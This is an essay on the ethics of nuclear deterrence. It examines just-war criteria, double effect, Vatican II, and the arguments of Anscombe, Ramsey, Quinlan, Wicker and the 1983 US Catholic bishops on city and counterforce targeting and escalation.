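# Whether a nuclear deterrent may be kept: just-war and Catholic arguments, and forces built to refuse indiscriminate attacks

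## What is being judged, and by which tests

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by the prospect of nuclear retaliation. Since the 1950s, philosophers, theologians and bishops have argued over whether a state may protect itself this way, given that the retaliation might kill enormous numbers of people who have no part in the fighting. In the pastoral letter *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the United States' National Conference of Catholic Bishops asked whether a nation may threaten what it may never do, and whether it may keep weapons that it may never use.

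The puzzle depends on the claim that some attacks are never permissible. Someone who regards the destruction of a city as a very great evil, to be weighed against other great evils, mainly faces a hard calculation. The bishops thought that some attacks are wrong whatever the consequences, but also that the threat of such attacks might be helping to prevent a war.

### How deterrence works

The philosopher Gregory Reichberg, in Nebel and Reichberg's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2015), describes a threat as a speech act in which one party tells another that it will intentionally cause some harm unless the other does, or refrains from doing, a stated thing. A threat is deterrent when it demands that the other party refrain from something.

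For the threat to work, a state needs both capability and credibility. Its weapons must survive an enemy's first strike, and the enemy must believe that a response would follow. The bishops added that stability requires both sides to refrain from deploying weapons that look suited to a first strike, because a government that fears losing its retaliatory force in a crisis has a reason to fire early. They also remarked that military planning becomes odd under these conditions, since states prepare on a vast scale for something they declare they do not want to do, and sometimes gain security by telling the adversary their plans.

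Most of the moral difficulty comes from the need to make the threat credible. Reichberg points out that a nuclear threat is credible only when the government making it can convey an intent to carry it out. Owning the weapons is therefore not enough, and the moral question covers the intentions of those who make the threat as well as the attack itself.

The moral judgment also depends on what the weapons would hit. A countervalue attack targets cities and their people, while a counterforce attack targets military forces and installations. During the Cold War, nuclear threats typically targeted cities, on the reasoning that a government most fears losing its own population. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment. Reichberg notes that the retaliation would not be defensive in the narrow sense, since the enemy's strike would already have landed. From the late 1960s, theorists such as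 Herman Kahn explored more limited exchanges. Their work led to the idea of deterrence by denial, in which the nuclear response would hit the offensive itself (Soviet armies advancing into Western Europe, for example) and cancel whatever the attacker had gained.

A government's public statements about its nuclear targets may differ from its military plans. The bishops called the public account "declaratory policy" and the real targeting plans "action policy". American declaratory policy had gone through several stages, including "massive retaliation" and "flexible response", but the bishops found that action policy had stayed substantially the same. Mathias Nebel and Giovanni Giudetti, in their *Introduction to Texts of the Catholic Church Regarding Nuclear Deterrence*, conclude that a moral judgment has to cover the plans as well as the public statements. A government might publicly renounce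 attacks on cities but keep them on its target lists, or it might bluff by threatening cities it never intends to strike.

### The right to fight and the way of fighting

The tests come from the just-war tradition, a body of thought about when and how states may use force. Reichberg explains that its Catholic form appeals to natural law, the moral norms that anyone can reach by reason without accepting a revelation. Bishops have therefore felt entitled to address these arguments to governments and unbelievers.

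The just-war tradition judges the decision to go to war (*jus ad bellum*) separately from conduct within it (*jus in bello*). Begby, Reichberg and Syse (2012), in *Ethics of War Part II*, list the usual criteria. A state may go to war only as a last resort, and only with a just cause, legitimate authority, right intention, proportionality and a reasonable hope of success. Once at war, it must use proportionate means and discriminate between combatants and civilians. A country with every right to resist an unprovoked invasion therefore still does wrong if its gunners shell a hospital, and an invader still had no right to start the war even if its troops spare every civilian.

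Resisting a nuclear-armed aggressor may be just, as defenders of nuclear deterrence often begin by arguing, but that does not settle whether the means are permissible. Good results do not settle it either. In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Thomas Hurka stresses that just-war theory is not a theory of best consequences, since it can forbid a war that would turn out better than any alternative if there is no aggression, genocide or similar wrong to resist.

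### Discrimination, proportionality and double effect

Discrimination is the rule that non-combatants may never be the target of attack, and an attack that breaks it is indiscriminate. A commander who shells a school to demoralise the soldiers whose children study there clearly breaks the rule. The rule also excludes weapons that nobody can direct at soldiers alone. Reichberg gives the example of poisoning springs, which the ancient Romans already considered illicit. The bishops conceded that the boundary is sometimes hard to draw, as with a munitions factory in the middle of a city, but they denied that any sensible definition of a combatant could include schoolchildren, hospital patients, farmers or the average industrial worker.

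Proportionality is the rule that the foreseen harm from an otherwise permissible attack must not outweigh the good it can achieve. Suppose a sniper is firing from the roof of a crowded apartment block. He is a legitimate target, but destroying the whole building with artillery to kill him does disproportionate harm, even if nobody is aiming at the tenants. The same rule applies to a war as a whole. During the Vietnam War, the American bishops concluded that the devastation had become so great that they could no longer regard continuing the war as justified.

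The phrase "otherwise permissible" matters because proportionality is a further test, applied only to attacks that have already passed the test of discrimination. An attack that fails discrimination remains impermissible, however much good a government expects from it.

Double effect connects the two rules. It is the principle that one may sometimes accept, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that one may never intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person under attack may use force that kills the assailant, so long as he intends to save his own life and uses no more violence than he needs. Later Catholic writers set four conditions:

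- The act must be good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
- The person acting must intend the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect must not be the means by which the good effect comes about.
- There must be a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

In the standard medical example, a doctor gives a dying patient a large dose of morphine to relieve pain, foreseeing that it may shorten the patient's life. This principle permits her to do so, but it forbids giving the same dose in order to kill. (According to the encyclopedia, opioids given for pain do not tend to hasten death, so the case is only an illustration.) The military example compares a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die, with a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's will. Both may kill the same number of people with equal certainty.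 They differ in that the tactical bomber would still achieve his aim if all the civilians somehow escaped, while the terror bomber would fail.

Double effect is much narrower than a general licence to cause harm so long as one regrets it, though people often take it for one. A doctor who treated kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine could not defend herself by saying that she merely foresaw the death. Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that those who cause such side effects must also accept some extra risk, or give up some advantage, to reduce them. A more basic difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of closeness, is that some harms are so close to the chosen means that it seems artificial to deny that the agent intends them. The encyclopedia reports no clear resolution, and the problem plainly arises for anyone who proposes to aim a nuclear weapon at a barracks inside a city.

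### What the Second Vatican Council decided

The Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops, addressed these questions in *Gaudium et spes* (1965). In section 79 the bishops accepted that governments have a right of legitimate defence once peaceful means are exhausted, as long as no international authority can protect them. They added that the outbreak of war does not make every act by the warring parties permissible. In section 80 they made their one formal declaration on the subject, that any act of war aimed indiscriminately at destroying entire cities, or extensive areas along with their population, is "a crime against God and ...".

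Some press reports gave the impression that the council was condemning nuclear weapons as such. Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian at Princeton, replied in *The Vatican Council on Modern War* (1966) that it had condemned a kind of act. Conventional bombing can be such an act too, and a nuclear strike on another sort of target would need a separate judgment. Ramsey also noted that Pius XII and John XXIII had mostly condemned aggressive war and warned that modern weapons were likely to prove disproportionate even in defence, whereas the council gave first place to discrimination. This makes the prohibition firmer, because a ban on targeting non-combatants does not shift with the stakes as a judgment of proportion can. Ramsey admitted to being perhaps "inordinately gratified" by a text that agreed with him so well, but the council's words "aimed indiscriminately" support his reading.

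The council was far more guarded about deterrence. Section 81 records that many people regard the accumulation of weapons as the most effective way to keep "peace of a sort". The bishops set the matter aside with the phrase "Whatever be the facts about this method of deterrence". They denounced the arms race as a trap that injures the poor and called for disarmament by agreement, at an equal pace on all sides.

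Nebel and Giudetti think that the council deliberately avoided discussing the paradox, and the drafting history that Ramsey recounts supports them. An early draft contained a paragraph suggesting that possession of the weapons might be the last remaining way to peace, and the council removed it. Others wanted the council at least not to approve possession if it could not condemn it. Eleven prelates, inspired by Archbishop Philip Hannan of New Orleans, pressed for a plain statement that deterrence lessens the danger of war, but failed.

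Ramsey inferred that deterrence remained morally permissible, if only just. He could point to section 79, where the council praised soldiers who do their duty properly for contributing to peace. But this inference is weaker than his reading of section 80, because declining to condemn a practice is not the same as permitting it. The American bishops later read the same passage as containing no specific moral judgment on deterrence. Ramsey granted that the council might have made clear that a deterrent should not threaten indiscriminate acts.

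### How much authority these texts carry

A council of the world's bishops, acting with the pope, ranks near the top of Catholic teaching authority, but its statements do not all carry equal weight. In a note to *Gaudium et spes*, the bishops explained that its second part, which includes the chapter on war, contains elements of both permanent and transitory value, and they told interpreters to bear changing circumstances in mind. The condemnation of city destruction, unlike the remarks about the state of the arms race in 1965, clearly belongs with the permanent elements. Ramsey observed that the council worded this condemnation in terms that carry the greatest moral authority.

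The weight of papal teaching also depends on the kind of document and how firmly the pope speaks. John Paul II's 1982 message to the United Nations, in which he judged deterrence acceptable as a step towards disarmament, was an address to a diplomatic session. He prefaced that judgment with "In current conditions", which tied it to the facts of the time.

A letter from one country's bishops has less authority than either, and the American bishops were unusually careful to say how much authority they claimed for each kind of statement. In some places they restated universally binding principles, such as non-combatant immunity and proportionality, and in others they repeated what popes and the council had taught. They also applied principles to particular cases, and wrote that these applications were "not binding in conscience", though Catholics should give them serious attention. They made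 this distinction because judging the American deterrent required knowing what its planners were targeting and whether anyone could keep a nuclear exchange limited, and bishops have no special competence in such things. People of good will could read the evidence differently, and the evidence could change.

The American and German bishops showed this in the same year, when they applied a shared moral tradition to the defence of Europe and reached different conclusions. The American bishops could see no situation that would justify starting a nuclear war on any scale. The German bishops, as Nebel and Giudetti report, gave some support to NATO's policy of flexible response and held that nuclear weapons might be needed to halt an overwhelming conventional attack.

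Even readers who grant bishops no authority can use the separation to see whether a conclusion rests on a moral premise or an estimate of fact, and so what they would have to dispute to reject it.

### The order of the questions

The American bishops judged the use of nuclear weapons before they judged deterrence, and Reichberg does the same. This order makes sense because nobody can say whether a threat is wrong without knowing what is being threatened. The first questions are therefore whether a nuclear attack would be murder, by the strict test that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe applied to the bombing of cities, and whether the answer changes if the attack is aimed only at military targets.

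If some of the attacks a deterrent threatens are forbidden, threatening them may also be wrong. That depends largely on conditional intention, a settled intention to do something if a stated event occurs, such as retaliating if attacked. A government that is bluffing has no such intention, and some writers have looked for other ways to deter without intending murder.

A deterrent may fail these tests and still be dangerous to give up overnight. That is why deterrence was conditionally accepted in 1982 and 1983, as tolerable only for a time, within limits and as a step towards disarmament. Whether a present-day arsenal keeps within those limits depends partly on what governments have done since.

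Leaders do not carry out nuclear attacks by themselves. The bishops asked who takes part in a nation's threat, whether government officials, military personnel or the citizens it is meant to defend. Military personnel need separate consideration because they can be executors. An executor is a person or machine that carries out an order to attack, as distinct from the leader who gives it. Executors ordered to destroy a city have to be judged on how they respond to that order.

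The final case is a force of refusing executors, built or trained not to carry out an indiscriminate attack, whoever orders it. A nation with such a force could not launch the kind of attack that the bishops said it may never launch, but it would still have to find out whether its enemies were deterred.

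## Deciding whether the threatened attack would be murder

In 1956 the University of Oxford proposed to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who as US president had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher at the university, unsuccessfully opposed the degree. In *Mr. Truman's Degree*, Anscombe (1956) argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. Most of the inhabitants of the two cities were innocent, and Truman chose to kill them as a means of making Japan surrender. She concluded that he had committed murder, which nobody may do whatever the benefits.

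This argument would be circular if "murder" just meant wrongful killing, since one would have to know that the bombing was wrong before calling it murder. *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder* (Stuchlik 2024) draws on Anscombe's unpublished papers to show that she rejected that definition. She thought murder was killing for which the killer bears a special kind of guilt, and that its clearest case was the intentional killing of the innocent. A philosopher can still hold that murder is sometimes justified, as she thought her Oxford colleagues were committed to holding, but must then defend it as murder.

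The argument applies to retaliation as well as to a first strike. In 1939 the British government promised President Roosevelt that it would not attack civilian populations unless the Germans did. Anscombe compared this attitude to boxing, where nobody promises to keep the rules once his opponent has dropped them. She argued that the ban on killing civilians is different because it does not rest on an agreement, so an enemy's breach does not release anyone from it.

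She also granted the point Truman's defenders thought most important, that the bombs probably saved a huge number of lives. But she replied that they did so only under conditions the Allies had created by insisting on unconditional surrender, even after Stalin told them that Japan had twice asked him to mediate. Her history is open to dispute, but the charge of murder does not depend on it. Even if the Allies had had no other way to end the war, they would still have killed innocent people as a means of ending it.

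### Who counts as innocent

Anscombe used "innocent" to mean "not harming". In the pamphlet, she counted people as innocent if they were neither fighting nor supplying fighters with the means of fighting. This excludes munitions workers but includes farmers, even if soldiers eat their wheat.

Whether a person may be attacked does not depend on his personal guilt. A conscript may have had no choice about joining the army, but he is doing harm and the other side may attack him. If he surrenders, he becomes innocent in the relevant sense, whatever he did the day before. She held that an army may also attack a sleeping camp, despite the objection that sleeping men harm nobody. She argued that what a person "is doing" can refer to his role as well as to his activity at that moment, and a soldier under arms has a harmful role even when asleep.

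Anscombe's *War and Murder* (1961), an essay for a Catholic book on nuclear weapons, changed the definition slightly. The people attacked must be engaged in an "objectively unjust proceeding" that the attacker has a right to make his concern, and usually they are unjustly attacking him. An invader therefore seems to have no right to kill even the soldiers who resist him. The change makes little difference for a country retaliating against an aggressor, because most people in the aggressor's cities are innocent on both definitions.

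British wartime propagandists had argued the opposite, that modern war was "indivisible" and anyone who bought a postage stamp or cooked a meal was contributing to the war effort. Anscombe questioned how this could apply to children and the aged. She replied that even in a modern war, a very large part of the enemy population is sick, old, young or simply keeping the life of the country going. An attacker might gain by killing such people, since an army needs the farmer's wheat, but that makes the farmer an obstacle to the attacker rather than an assailant.

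She did not claim to know exactly where the line falls, but she cited Dr Johnson's remark that twilight does not stop anyone from telling day from night. A lorry driver who carries both bread and shells may be hard to classify, but the population of a city is not. She gave the same answer to people who asked for an exact line between a means and a side effect. The answer is less satisfying in that case, because several of the attacks that nuclear planners have considered are hard to place on either side of the line.

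### Why this is no argument for pacifism

Anscombe thought pacifism false. She argued that laws need force behind them and that some people who resist the law will fight to the death, so rulers and their officers must sometimes kill. The authority that puts down violent gangs at home must also oppose enemies abroad. She accepted that soldiers intend to kill. Rulers choose the deaths of enemy fighters as a means, and they may do so because those fighters are doing harm that only fighting can stop. This reason does not justify killing people who are doing no harm.

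She went further and held that pacifists had helped to remove the limits on war by teaching that all killing is wicked. Most people who hear this do not become pacifists, but many come to believe that every war involves wickedness. Since they also believe they must sometimes fight, they conclude that they have already accepted evil and may as well do whatever wins. In the pamphlet she compared people who reason this way to a swindler who says he respects absolute honesty, but that it would mean owning no property, and who then carries on swindling. She traced the confusion to the phrase "war is evil". Being at war is a misfortune, and at least one side must be in the wrong, but it does not follow that everyone who fights does wrong.

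This is weak as an explanation of why the Allies bombed cities. Her evidence is mostly things she had often heard people say, and she does not show that Truman or the planners of area bombing reasoned this way. She herself named more direct causes, including hatred and the demand for unconditional surrender, and she allowed that pacifism was only one influence among several. She is more convincing when she denies that better weapons make massacre inevitable. She pointed out that Henry V, with much worse weapons, massacred far more civilians in France than Napoleon did.

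### The bomber who calls the deaths accidental

Anscombe asked why the bombing of cities had troubled so few Catholics, who could hardly claim ignorance of a law against killing the innocent. She attributed this to "double-think about double effect".

Anscombe thought the principle of double effect, which distinguishes intended results from foreseen ones, indispensable. Suppose that an innocent man will die unless someone does a wicked thing. If people were as answerable for the foreseen results of refusing as for their own acts, anyone who refused would be his murderer. People could then only weigh one evil against another, and no absolute prohibition would survive. The distinction also fits ordinary speech. A man who goes to prison rather than do something wrong knows that he will lose his job, but nobody would say that he loses it intentionally.

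In war the distinction protects an attacker who bombs munitions factories and naval dockyards as carefully as he can. Anscombe held that he is not a murderer, even if he knows as a statistical certainty that he will kill some innocent people. But carelessness about the possibilities can make him one. She printed a letter from a Dutch correspondent who said that the British had bombed the sea dykes of Zeeland to trap some retreating Germans and drowned hundreds of the islanders. She thought the writer had a point.

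Anscombe dates the abuse of the principle to the seventeenth century, when philosophers and theologians, influenced by Descartes, began to treat an intention as an inner act that a person can produce at will. If the goodness of an action depends on the intention, and the agent can choose the intention, he can make any action lawful by "directing" his intention suitably, which in practice means making a little speech to himself about what he means to be doing. Some moralists had used this reasoning to excuse a servant who holds the ladder for his criminal master, so long as the servant is only trying to keep his job. The Holy See had repeatedly condemned such doctrines. Anscombe had already written *Intention* (1957), and the philosopher Rachael Wiseman has shown that the book grew out of Anscombe's public disputes of those years, including the one over Truman's degree.

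A devout bomber pilot with orders to destroy a city so that its government will surrender might regret the deaths but call them accidental, because he means to end the war. Ending the war is his goal, but the charge against him concerns his means. Whatever he tells himself, he is carrying incendiaries because they burn houses, and he aims at the districts where the houses are closest together. Anscombe called it nonsense to pretend that one does not intend the means one has chosen. She knew a Catholic boy whose schoolmaster had taught him to regard the presence of people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when the bombs fell, as accidental.

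The pilot could better defend himself by saying that his means was the destruction of factories, railways and housing, and that he would have succeeded just as well if everyone had left the night before. This seems to put him in the same position as the tactical bomber. Anscombe had answered this in the pamphlet, where she wrote that an attacker can sometimes reach what he wants to destroy only by making his target something that includes large numbers of innocent people. He cannot then say that they died by accident, and his action is murder. The pilot's target was a city, which includes its people as well as its buildings. Deng (2025), in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Just War, Legitimate Killing, and Double Effect*, finds that she draws the same distinction in her war essays, between harming one group by accident while attacking another and attacking a whole group to destroy the legitimate targets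 within it.

This was her answer to the problem of closeness, and it anticipates the Second Vatican Council's condemnation of acts of war aimed at entire cities. She asserted it more than argued for it, but it defeats the pilot's defence. It applies less clearly to an attacker who aims at a barracks inside the city with a weapon that will destroy the rest of the city too, because he can name a purely military target.

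### What she said about war with Russia

*War and Murder* ends by discussing the Cold War. Anscombe had heard Catholics say that defending the Church's existence and liberty in the West justified anything. She replied that Catholics who accept the need to be ready for a war with Russia "involving the deliberate massacre of cities" should also be ready to tell God that they broke his law because they did not believe his promises. She was condemning a war in which the West deliberately massacres cities, and this excuse for it. Elsewhere she called it unimaginable that the Great Powers could fight each other without enormous massacres of civilians, but she also insisted that there were other wars.

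Neither work contains a theory of deterrence. She did not object to discouraging an attack by being ready to fight, since she thought Finland remained free partly because its military preparedness would have made it hard to subjugate. In 1956 she saw no good ground to hope that the horror of atomic weapons would keep the peace for long, and she wrote that people were now manufacturing weapons whose sole point was to massacre cities. She did not discuss a government that keeps such weapons while bluffing, and her phrase about being "prepared to wage" such a war only touches on conditional intention. Her verdict that a countervalue attack is murder applies to the act itself.

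### Whether better rules would prevent the double-think

Stanley Windass (1963) took up her phrase in *Double Think and Double Effect*, published in the Dominican journal *Blackfriars*. He belonged to the Catholic peace group PAX and shared her horror of city bombing, but he doubted that the fault lay only in the misuse of a sound principle.

Windass's main example was the raid on Hamburg in July 1943, when incendiary bombs set the centre of the city ablaze. A defender of the raid can argue without much trouble that it met the four conditions of double effect. On this argument, the planners intended to weaken the German war effort, they achieved this by destroying the city's physical structures, independently of the deaths of the people there, and a shorter war would prevent countless casualties. Windass expected that moralists could argue either way, while other people would feel that there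 was something rather silly about the whole discussion.

He traced the trouble further back than Descartes. The Spanish theologians who worked out the conditions in the sixteenth century were mostly trying to relieve scrupulous people of needless guilt. They considered a girl who knows that walking through the streets will arouse the local youths, and a classics student who has to read Martial's salacious poems. Neither intends the bad effect in any sense of the word. Then the theologians added killing in self-defence. Aquinas had taught that a private person may not intend to kill his attacker. Later Catholics took this to mean that he may kill on purpose, in the ordinary sense, provided that he does not "intend" the killing in a special theological sense. With two senses of the word available, a moralist could excuse dropping phosphorus bombs on Hamburg by the same reasoning as the girl's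 walk, without noticing how different the cases were.

This criticism partly applies to Anscombe. She accepted the rule about private self-defence and admitted that in some such cases the distinction is "a fine one". But she had refused to extend the rule to soldiers, because she thought anyone who could fool himself in that way could justify any atrocity.

Windass concluded that better rules would not solve the problem. In his view, moralists derive their rules from judgments people already make about particular cases, as grammarians derive theirs from the way people speak, and neither should overrule the material they started from. This is persuasive about how clever people come to excuse terrible things, but it offers very little to use against an official who has looked at Hamburg and sincerely judges the raid was right. Anscombe's account at least lets one ask him what he made the object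 of his attack.

### Quinlan, Wicker and the order to a submarine

Michael Quinlan, a Catholic and a senior official in Britain's Ministry of Defence, agreed with Anscombe about attacking cities but thought that some nuclear attacks might be permissible. In *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, Quinlan (1987) took it for granted that an attack meant essentially to destroy population could not be justified, even in reprisal. He also thought it incoherent to keep weapons for deterrence while holding that any use of them would be wrong. He therefore looked for attacks that could stop an aggressor without a massive assault on cities as such, for example by disrupting its economy, weakening its government's control or reducing its capacity for conquest abroad.

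Quinlan expected that very large numbers of civilians would probably die. But he argued that the certainty of such deaths could not be enough to condemn an attack, because major war has long involved that certainty and most moralists have tolerated it. He called the deaths "unpurposed" and treated them as a matter of proportionality. Almost everyone would accept a hundred unpurposed deaths to stop a tyrant's aggression, but would reject a hundred million. The limit must lie somewhere in between, and it varies with the evil of letting the aggressor win. Quinlan reasoned in the same way about fallout. If defeating a new Hitler would cause ten or a hundred deaths from radiation, few people would call the defeat immoral for that reason, so radiation deaths belong in the same calculation as the others.

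Brian Wicker, a Catholic peace campaigner who had corresponded with him, regarded this as the old double-think. *Double Effect* (Wicker, 2009) begins with an example that Quinlan had suggested. A man driving down the motorway unavoidably kills some flies on his windscreen. Their deaths are a side effect, because killing them is no part of driving. Wicker agreed, but added that this depends on how one describes what the man is doing. If an entomologist has asked him to collect some flies, he is also collecting flies, even though he drives in exactly the same way, and under that description their deaths are not a side effect.

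Wicker then supposed that the law forbids killing bees, and that some bees are also certain to hit the windscreen. The driver cannot do what Fred asks without killing them. If he pleads that he intended to kill only the flies, he is treating his intention as a searchlight that he can point at one part of his action while leaving the rest in the dark. Rewording the request does not help, because a request to kill only flies is impossible to carry out, and if Fred merely asks him to drive, both of them know that bees will die and both must answer for it. But if a net kept out most of the bees, the driver could truthfully say that he was driving with the net in place. The deaths of the few that got through would then be side effects, though too many would still be disproportionate.

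The flies stand for combatants and the bees for civilians. Wicker imagined a submarine commander with orders to explode a nuclear weapon at the Soviet naval headquarters near Murmansk. The commander could not obey an order to kill only combatants, and an order to fire even though civilians will certainly die would be an order to commit a crime. Accurate aiming does not serve as a net, because families living on the base are within lethal range of even a perfectly aimed weapon. Wicker could think of no wording of the order that would turn most of the deaths into side effects, and he invited readers to suggest one. A court would then have to judge the suggested wording, since a nuclear power should not judge its own case.

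Quinlan died in February 2009, before he could reply, but Anscombe's own work provides a good reply. Wicker defines a side effect as something for which the agent is not answerable, so he concludes that the bees' deaths cannot be side effects, because Fred and the driver must answer for them. But people have to answer for side effects too. Stuchlik explains that Anscombe distinguished being accountable for a death, which means that others may demand an explanation, from being guilty of it. Someone who takes a medicine knowing that it will upset his stomach brings on the stomach-ache voluntarily and can explain why, but the stomach-ache is not part of his purpose. A commander must likewise account for the civilian deaths he foresaw, and his explanation may be good or bad. If foreseeing those deaths were the same as intending them, the careful bomber of dockyards would also be a murderer.

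In *On Nuclear Deterrence*, Wicker (2012) made a stronger point against Quinlan's last book, which defined a deliberate attack on innocents as one that "positively desired and purposed" the harm to them. Wicker objected that the issue is intention, which differs from desire. The objection is sound. A bomber who kills the people of a city to force a surrender may hate doing it, but he still intends their deaths as his means. His attack would still fail Quinlan's earlier conditions, however. In 1987 Quinlan required planners to seek their results without civilian deaths and to keep any such deaths to a minimum, which nobody can do if the plan works by killing civilians.

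The Murmansk strike is harder to judge because the civilian deaths would be certain but not part of the plan. Anscombe later took a view less helpful to Quinlan than her remarks about dockyards. In two essays of 1982, which Stuchlik discusses, she imagined cave explorers trapped by rising water behind a man stuck in the exit. Blowing him up with dynamite would be murder. If they instead opened another exit by moving a rock, which would then roll down and crush his head, his death would be a side effect. She suggested that this might also be murder, because the nature of the case makes his death certain. Setting off a nuclear explosion next to the families at a naval base looks very similar to moving the rock.

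Stuchlik objects that the same reasoning would condemn ordinary bombing of military targets with civilians close by, which the doctrine of double effect has traditionally allowed. He is more inclined to say that moving the rock is not murder. On his reading, Anscombe placed the intentional killing of the innocent in the "hard core" of murder, where no benefit can excuse it. Around this core is a blurred area of unintended killings, which may or may not be murder depending on the risks and on the good and harm involved. A countervalue attack belongs in the core, while the commander's strike on Murmansk belongs in the blurred area. Judging that strike would require knowing how many people live within range, what it would achieve and whether a smaller weapon would do.

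## Judging attacks aimed only at military targets

The strike on Murmansk that Quinlan and Wicker argued about involved one weapon and one headquarters. Cold War plans involved thousands of weapons, so moralists also had to ask whether a state could justly fight a whole nuclear war if it aimed only at military targets.

Paul Ramsey gave the best-known argument that a nuclear attack aimed only at military targets might be just. In *War and the Christian Conscience* (1961) and *The Just War* (1968), he held that a nuclear war could be just only if it was a counterforce war, and he thought the prospect of such a war could deter an enemy. The magazine Providence (2019) traces the first book's subtitle, "How Shall Modern War Be Conducted Justly?", to his dissatisfaction with pacifists, who had nothing to say about a war once it had started except "stop". In 1962 Christianity Today's *Review of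 Current Religious Thought* reported general agreement among other Christian writers that a just war would have to be "counter-forces" warfare with limited objectives.

### Why Ramsey made one rule absolute

Ramsey thought that Christians may fight because they must love their neighbours. In *The Just War* he asked what the Good Samaritan should have done if he had arrived while the robbers were still attacking the traveller. Love for the victim would have given him a reason to use force against the robbers, but not to attack their children, even if that had been the quickest way to stop them. Like Anscombe, Ramsey concluded that no benefit could justify attacking people who are doing no harm, so he treated discrimination as absolute.

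He regarded proportionality as a matter of political prudence. Statesmen and citizens have to judge whether the damage is "a proportionate cost to pay or exact" for the political goods at stake.

The political scientist Robert W. Tucker objected that this left far too large a loophole. Political Theology's *The Nuclear Revolution and the Bellum Contra Bellum Justum* describes his exchange with Ramsey after the Second Vatican Council. Tucker complained that the council had condemned only the indiscriminate destruction of cities, so a government could destroy a city and claim it had been aiming at something else. He argued that an attacker who foresees civilian deaths also intends them, and that the deaths become part of the means of destroying the target. Ramsey accepted that an attack could level a city and kill its inhabitants without breaking the rule of discrimination, so long as the attacker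 aimed at a legitimate military target and the deaths were incidental to destroying it.

Ramsey made the stronger argument about means, because the deaths of nearby families do nothing to disable a missile silo. But his answer leaves proportionality as the only rule protecting those families. He knew this, and insisted that a perfectly discriminate attack could still do far too much harm.

Ramsey also had to assume that leaders could keep a counterforce war limited. The council had warned that modern war provides "a kind of occasion" for atrocities, and that a chain of events might drive people to commit them. Ramsey stressed that an occasion is not a compulsion. The council then begged political and military leaders to prevent this, which would have been pointless if nobody could control events. The plea supports his claim that the council did not think escalation inevitable, but it does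 not show how likely escalation is, and the American bishops' case against nuclear war depends largely on that likelihood.

### Sixty targets in Moscow

While drafting *The Challenge of Peace*, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops tried to find out whether the United States planned to attack cities. William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote to them in January 1983 that the United States did not target "the Soviet civilian population as such", but threatened the Soviet armed forces and the industry that would sustain them in a war. He added that it would be irresponsible to suggest that heavily populated areas were safe from attack, because the Soviet government might then move more of its forces into them.

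The bishops accepted that this policy satisfied the rule of discrimination, at least in principle. The list of targets troubled them much more. According to the studies they cited, the American war plan identified 60 "military" targets in Moscow alone and 40,000 across the Soviet Union. Officials told the bishops that they hoped to keep any nuclear exchange limited but were prepared to retaliate massively. The officials also agreed that a substantial exchange, even one limited to "military" targets, would kill nearly the same number of people as a deliberate attack on cities.

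This is mainly because military facilities and factories stand among people's homes. The bishops also quoted the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, which had pointed out that military facilities are so widespread that destroying them would take many weapons, and that winds would spread the radiation over large areas.

The bishops accepted that deaths on this scale might be unintended and judged them by proportionality, rather than arguing that the scale proved an intent to kill civilians. They thought a planner who chose sixty sites in Moscow could do a grave wrong even if he had no wish to kill Muscovites. They called it "an inadequate moral posture" to rely on non-combatant immunity alone, and they judged that strikes on military or industrial targets in populated areas could well be disproportionate even if they were not intended to be indiscriminate. They wrote that it would take a perverted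 policy or casuistry to try to justify "unintentionally" killing a million innocent people because they happened to live near a militarily significant target.

A weakness of relying on proportionality is that the verdict depends on predicting how many people will die and what the attack will achieve, and a government that believes its survival is at stake may weigh these differently. The bishops granted that such judgments are open to dispute but thought that some actions are clearly disproportionate. Sixty nuclear explosions in Moscow would surely be clearly disproportionate. Anscombe's stricter account might condemn that attack without weighing deaths against benefits, since planners who choose sixty aiming points in one city have arguably made the city their target. Neither argument obviously condemns an attack on a remote base.

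### Whether a limited war would stay limited

Defenders of counterforce war could reply that a government doesn't have to fire at 40,000 targets. It might use a few weapons, choose the targets carefully and then stop. The bishops answered with six questions, most of them about whether anyone could keep a war within such limits.

They asked whether leaders would know enough about what was happening, and whether leaders under stress, with little time and only fragmentary reports, could make the extraordinarily precise decisions needed to keep the exchange limited. General A. S. Collins, a former deputy commander of the US Army in Europe, had written that he saw no way to control escalation, given the lack of information, the pressure of time and the deadly results on both sides.

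Third, the bishops asked whether commanders could keep to "discriminate targeting" amid the destruction and confusion of a war fought over great distances with aircraft and missiles. Harold Brown, as secretary of defense, had reported in 1978 that both sides would probably lose control, especially if command centres came under attack. Fourth, the bishops asked what assurance anyone had against computer errors in a nuclear exchange, given the accidents that had already happened in peacetime.

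The other two questions would matter even if everyone stayed in control. The bishops asked whether a war that strategists defined as limited would still cause millions of casualties. They also asked how limited the long-term effects of radiation, famine, social fragmentation and economic dislocation would be. A government might therefore limit a nuclear war and still do disproportionate harm.

The bishops acknowledged that the debate was inconclusive and that everyone was relying on hypothetical projections, but they placed the burden of proof on those who believed that meaningful limits were possible. This largely settles the matter, because no two states have ever fought each other with nuclear weapons and so nobody can produce the proof. Collins and Brown offered informed judgments, but they had no experience of such a war either. The best reason for placing the burden there is that wrongly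 trusting a nuclear war to stay limited may help to destroy several countries, which is far worse than giving up a useful military option because of a mistaken doubt.

### Starting a nuclear war

The same estimate of risk led the bishops to reject first use. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war in Europe. Suppose it fired one small nuclear weapon at a column of tanks on an empty plain. The attack would be discriminate, and its immediate harm might be proportionate, but the bishops would still have condemned it because of the risk of escalation. Expert witnesses had told them that the number of weapons used would rise quickly and that the targets would expand beyond the military. Part of this danger depends on other people's choices, but a judgment of proportionality has to count foreseeable reactions as well as blast and fallout.

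The bishops also thought that a fragile political, psychological and moral barrier had stood between conventional and nuclear war since 1945, and that whoever crossed it would bear a distinct responsibility, however small the first weapon. They could therefore condemn starting a nuclear war on any scale without showing that each possible use would itself kill too many people.

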